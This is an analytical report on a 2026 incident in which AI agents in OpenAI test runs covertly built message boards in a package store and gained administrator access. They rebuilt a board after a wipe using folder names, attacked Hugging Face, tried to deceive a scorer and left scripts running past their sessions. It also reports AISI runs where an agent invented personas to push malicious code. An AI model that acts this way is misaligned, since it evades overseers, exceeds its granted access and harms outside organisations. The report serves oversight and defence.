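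According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the first known file an agent wrote to the store dates from 20 April 2026. The first message came on 12 May, during a training run. An agent needed a protein database it could not reach, reasoned that an agent in another environment might have it, and left a note asking for a copy. The next day, other agents found notes like this one and began adding their own. The agents set up the board using credentials that OpenAI had given the runs for installing packages, and did not exploit any vulnerability to do so.

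Boards like this can start from a note or file that an agent left for its own use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how an agent would leave a note or file on an outside system, usually as a memory for itself. Other agents that found it would realize they could use the same place to work together. An operator who removes only the files that look like messages could therefore miss the one that starts a board.

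OpenAI staff saw parts of this activity as it happened. An internal team observed an agent using the board in late May. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the store as a message board. The staff advised that the test did not need to stop. By then, agents had used information from the board to reach the internet and had gained administrator access to the store.

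### The wipe and the second board

The agents used the store so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day, OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and preserved the old storage, including evidence that a wipe could have destroyed. A rebuilt store came online on 6 July at 01:16 UTC. OpenAI had removed the shared credentials from the runs, blocked the known route to administrator access and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make.

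The rebuilt store started empty, so the old messages were gone. OpenAI calls this a side effect, because the people leading the response did not yet know that the board existed or how much it mattered.

| Time in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April, 07:59 | An agent writes the first known file to the store |
| 12 May, 17:06 | An agent leaves the first message for others |
| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents gain administrator access to the store |
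| 4 July, late | The store fails |
| 6 July, 01:16 | The rebuilt store comes online, without the old messages |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July, 16:01 | A new board begins, written in folder names |
| 13 July, 08:46 | Agents regain administrator access |
| 19 July | Agents running another model reuse material left in the store |
| 20 July | OpenAI shuts down the board |

The new board appeared 62 hours and 45 minutes after the rebuild. That figure overstates how long the wipe was effective, because the tests did not resume until 7 July. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined transcripts with Redwood Research. The earliest run in those transcripts began at about 21:00 on 7 July, about 19 hours before the new board appeared.

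METR puts the first real message on this board at about 23:00 on 8 July, later than OpenAI's time of 16:01. The agent that sent it had discovered seven hours earlier that it could create folders in the store, so OpenAI's time probably marks a test folder rather than a message.

The rebuild had not closed every way of writing. The minimal permissions an agent needed to install packages also let it create folders. Some agents had already found another method, requesting web pages with made-up names. The store recorded the names, and other agents could read them. A rule against uploading files would not have prevented this, because requesting a page was enough to leave a record.

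### Why the board came back

Most of the evidence suggests that the later agents did not continue the first board from surviving messages. OpenAI attests that the rebuild erased all the old messages, and the way the new board started fits that account. The new board's founder, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841, was looking for useful code in the store when it found that it could create folders. It noticed that many other agents were using the same store, concluded that its own task was impossible, and then used a folder name to ask for help. It did not know that other agents were already exchanging messages through page names. Agents had thus found two methods independently within hours, and neither relied on the plain text files used in May.

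This evidence has two possible gaps. OpenAI's timeline lists a second copy of the package store, where agents exchanged messages on 17 June, and it is unclear whether the company wiped that copy too. An agent that kept running through the rebuild could also have carried old messages over in its context. OpenAI logged three failed attempts to reach outside sites through the rebuilt store on 6 July, which suggests some agents were active that day. But METR's transcripts cover the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the main board up to 13 July, and all of those agents started after the wipe.

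A habit learned in training is harder to rule out. While the first board existed, OpenAI trained the model behind most of the July activity. If the board helped a run earn more reward, training could have strengthened a tendency to look for other agents and leave notes for them. That tendency could lead new agents to start another board in an empty store, even though the weights would not carry over any particular message.

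OpenAI reviewed the reasoning that agents wrote down during one of the model's training runs. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI concludes that training reinforced the behaviour and probably made the package store a more obvious place for a message board in July. It suspects that the habit began with training in which agents benefited from collaborating through an official tool.

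The rise is consistent with a learned habit, but it does not show that the July board depended on one. As far as anyone knows, the store held no earlier board for agents to learn from when they started the May board. Identical instances could also have had the idea independently. PHASEONE10841's reasoning reads like a new discovery, although a trained tendency could influence what an agent tries without appearing in its reasoning as a memory. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to repeat the test with a version of the model that had never trained beside a shared store. Its technical report contains no such comparison.

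The second board developed much faster. In May and June, agents took 45 days to get from their first message to administrator access, and in July they took less than five. Training may explain part of this, but OpenAI also launched tens of thousands of agents in July, many of which ran for days.

The evidence therefore suggests that the wipe removed the board's contents but left the conditions that had produced the board. A learned habit was probably one of those conditions, though nobody has shown that it was necessary.

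Retained contents did matter later in the month. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in a part of the store that any run could read, and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI had given this model different final training, so a shared habit is a less likely explanation than the retained material. A wipe a few days earlier would at least have forced the agents to start again.

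### What agents did with the second board

METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the new board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. A nightly wipe would have come too late to prevent this growth, and agents that were still running could have reposted whatever they had in their contexts. The July rebuild was more thorough in this respect because it took place while the cybersecurity tests were paused.

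Folder names could carry a lot of data. Agents cut files into pieces, wrote each piece as a folder name and reassembled the files on the receiving side. METR identified 5,855 files in about 1.05 million such entries. At 255 bytes a name, these entries could hold about 267 megabytes, more than 70 times the size of the compiler's code.

Most of the messages passed between agents running at the same time, but some were handovers to newer agents. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 posted its notes as an encoded file. After reading them, the new agent skipped inspecting some source code because PHASEONE10841 had already done it. The new agent later coordinated hundreds of agents, and while it was active it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

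Containers sometimes reset, which erased the agent's memory and returned it to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. Agents seem to have begun saving notes there for this reason. Some also left scripts in their containers to report on the scoring process after their runs had ended, and a few of these reports arrived. Destroying each sandbox after scoring would not have prevented them, because the scripts only needed to work until scoring ended.

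The difficulty of the tasks helps explain why agents went looking for one another. In ExploitGym, the test behind the July activity, an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of text as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. A previously unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a previously solved one. Agents that used more reasoning on their task were also more likely to join.

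The board spread mistakes as well as discoveries. Within four hours, according to METR, agents had found a way to work out the required text for any task without doing the task. But they had also read that the scorer would check how they obtained the text, so they believed this answer would fail. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and they could have passed by submitting the text. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and most of those who attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

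The attack also gives some support to Redwood Research's argument that aims can spread through notes. Of 533 agents that were already active on the board, more than 90% joined the attack, although agents often recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned that its "task [was] impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. Restraint could spread too. When an agent asked whether it should email a real researcher to request data access, another objected and the first dropped the plan. However, the agents' goal was to pass a test, and nothing suggests that lasting hostility towards OpenAI spread between them.

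### What the investigators could check

For the outside investigation, two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts. They took a random sample of 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that created them. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

The investigators had so much text to read that they had to delegate most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They had no access to the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

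The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. Their own evidence shows how the second board began, but OpenAI is the only source for the claims that the rebuild erased every message and that training reinforced the behaviour.

### Messages on the open internet

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not need to repurpose a package store. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models in July 2026. Each run had an isolated virtual machine, and no agent tried to break out of it. In 10 runs, however, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

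One agent left public messages on GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them.

Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that the GPT-5.6 Sol run used an account inherited from an earlier run. All the other runs with unsanctioned actions were Mythos runs, so the account probably came from one of those. If so, it passed between models with different weights, made by rival companies. A successor may not need its predecessor's trained habits if the predecessor leaves clear instructions.

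AISI's figures imply that 9 of the 43 Mythos runs, about one in five, went outside the exercise. These nine runs were not independent, since AISI attributes most of the actions to one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later runs used what earlier ones had left. Evaluators normally treat each run as a separate sample of a model's behaviour, but if runs can leave things for one another, the failure rate partly measures how far one run's behaviour has spread.

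In the most serious sequence, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered the Mythos sequence its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

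The refusal kept the harmful code out of the project, as a review gate should, but AISI and GitHub had to separately clear up the accounts, messages and files that the agent had left elsewhere. AISI also warns that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

### Unusual tests and unreported successes

Both organizations had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. They switched off filters that block dangerous requests, and OpenAI used simpler instructions than it gives its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it used the harness and instructions from its products. This is a good reason not to assume the July rates hold for agents that ordinary customers use. But the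 experiments measured break-ins. Leaving a note in a shared folder is a much smaller step, and its rate may not fall by as much.

Impossible tasks probably made the behaviour more common too. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going outside the exercise. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so better tasks would help but would not be enough to prevent the behaviour.

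Incident reports are also a poor guide to how often wiping fails. If a company clears a shared store and no board returns, it has nothing to report and may never learn that there was a board. If OpenAI had not restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the rebuild might have looked like a success. The second board shows that agents can undo the effect of a wipe within days, but it is only one published case.

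### Successive societies or note-taking

The writer Dwarkesh Patel described the OpenAI boards as "three consecutive secret AI civilizations", each growing out of the remains of the one before. Ben Thompson, who quotes Patel in the newsletter Stratechery, objects that there is no evidence that agents have volition or a sense of morality. In Thompson's view, stateless models have always had to write things down to get anything done, folder names were just another place to write, and the agents were pursuing a goal that OpenAI had set.

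Thompson is right that leaving notes does not require a special motive, and Anthropic and others routinely train or instruct their agents to do it. Thompson also writes that OpenAI gave the agents no instructions about what not to do, but according to METR, the instructions limited each agent to one specified weakness, and agents discussed that restriction at length before trying to get around it. Some also sacrificed their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. Pursuit of the assigned task does not by itself explain that sacrifice, but training that rewarded collaboration might, without any need for volition.

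Patel's description implies that each group inherited something from the last. That fits the agents of 19 July, who used material that earlier ones had left. It fits the new agents after the 6 July wipe less well, because they apparently inherited no messages, only weights that training had shaped while the first board was active. On the available evidence, a more thorough wipe probably would not have prevented the second board, because that board does not seem to have grown from remains of the first.

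### Closing the shared service

When OpenAI discovered the second board, it went much further than another wipe. On 20 July, it disabled 311 repositories in the package store that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that they had created. It cut off the research containers' access to the store and then removed the store from that environment. By 25 July, it had also stopped all training and use of the main model involved and the models derived from it, which dealt with any habit in those models' weights.

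In the new design, high-risk runs execute inside virtual machines, with separate network limits on the machine and on the cluster around it. These runs are not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly through another service. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that they can still use. It is also expanding automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning, and it is training models to be more cautious about messages from unverified sources.

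AISI is making some similar changes. It is adding finer network controls to its hacking exercises, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Its evaluators will have to justify giving agents internet access, and it will check that tasks have an intended solution.

There is little evidence yet on how well these measures work. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so it may not give the same early warning for a board that looks different. OpenAI's technical report does not describe repeating the July tests in the new environment, and METR's investigation did not cover the repairs.

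The changes also make agents less useful in some research settings, since a run can no longer fetch whatever package it needs from the old store. Some high-risk runs may still use a cached internet service if their work requires it, and that service could become another shared store. In July, agents left their messages in the package store's cache, so the repair depends partly on whether one run can still affect what the new cache shows to another. Agents with open internet access have more places to leave messages, such as the message board that collusion.wiki found on the public web, where OpenAI cannot delete messages by rebuilding its own systems.
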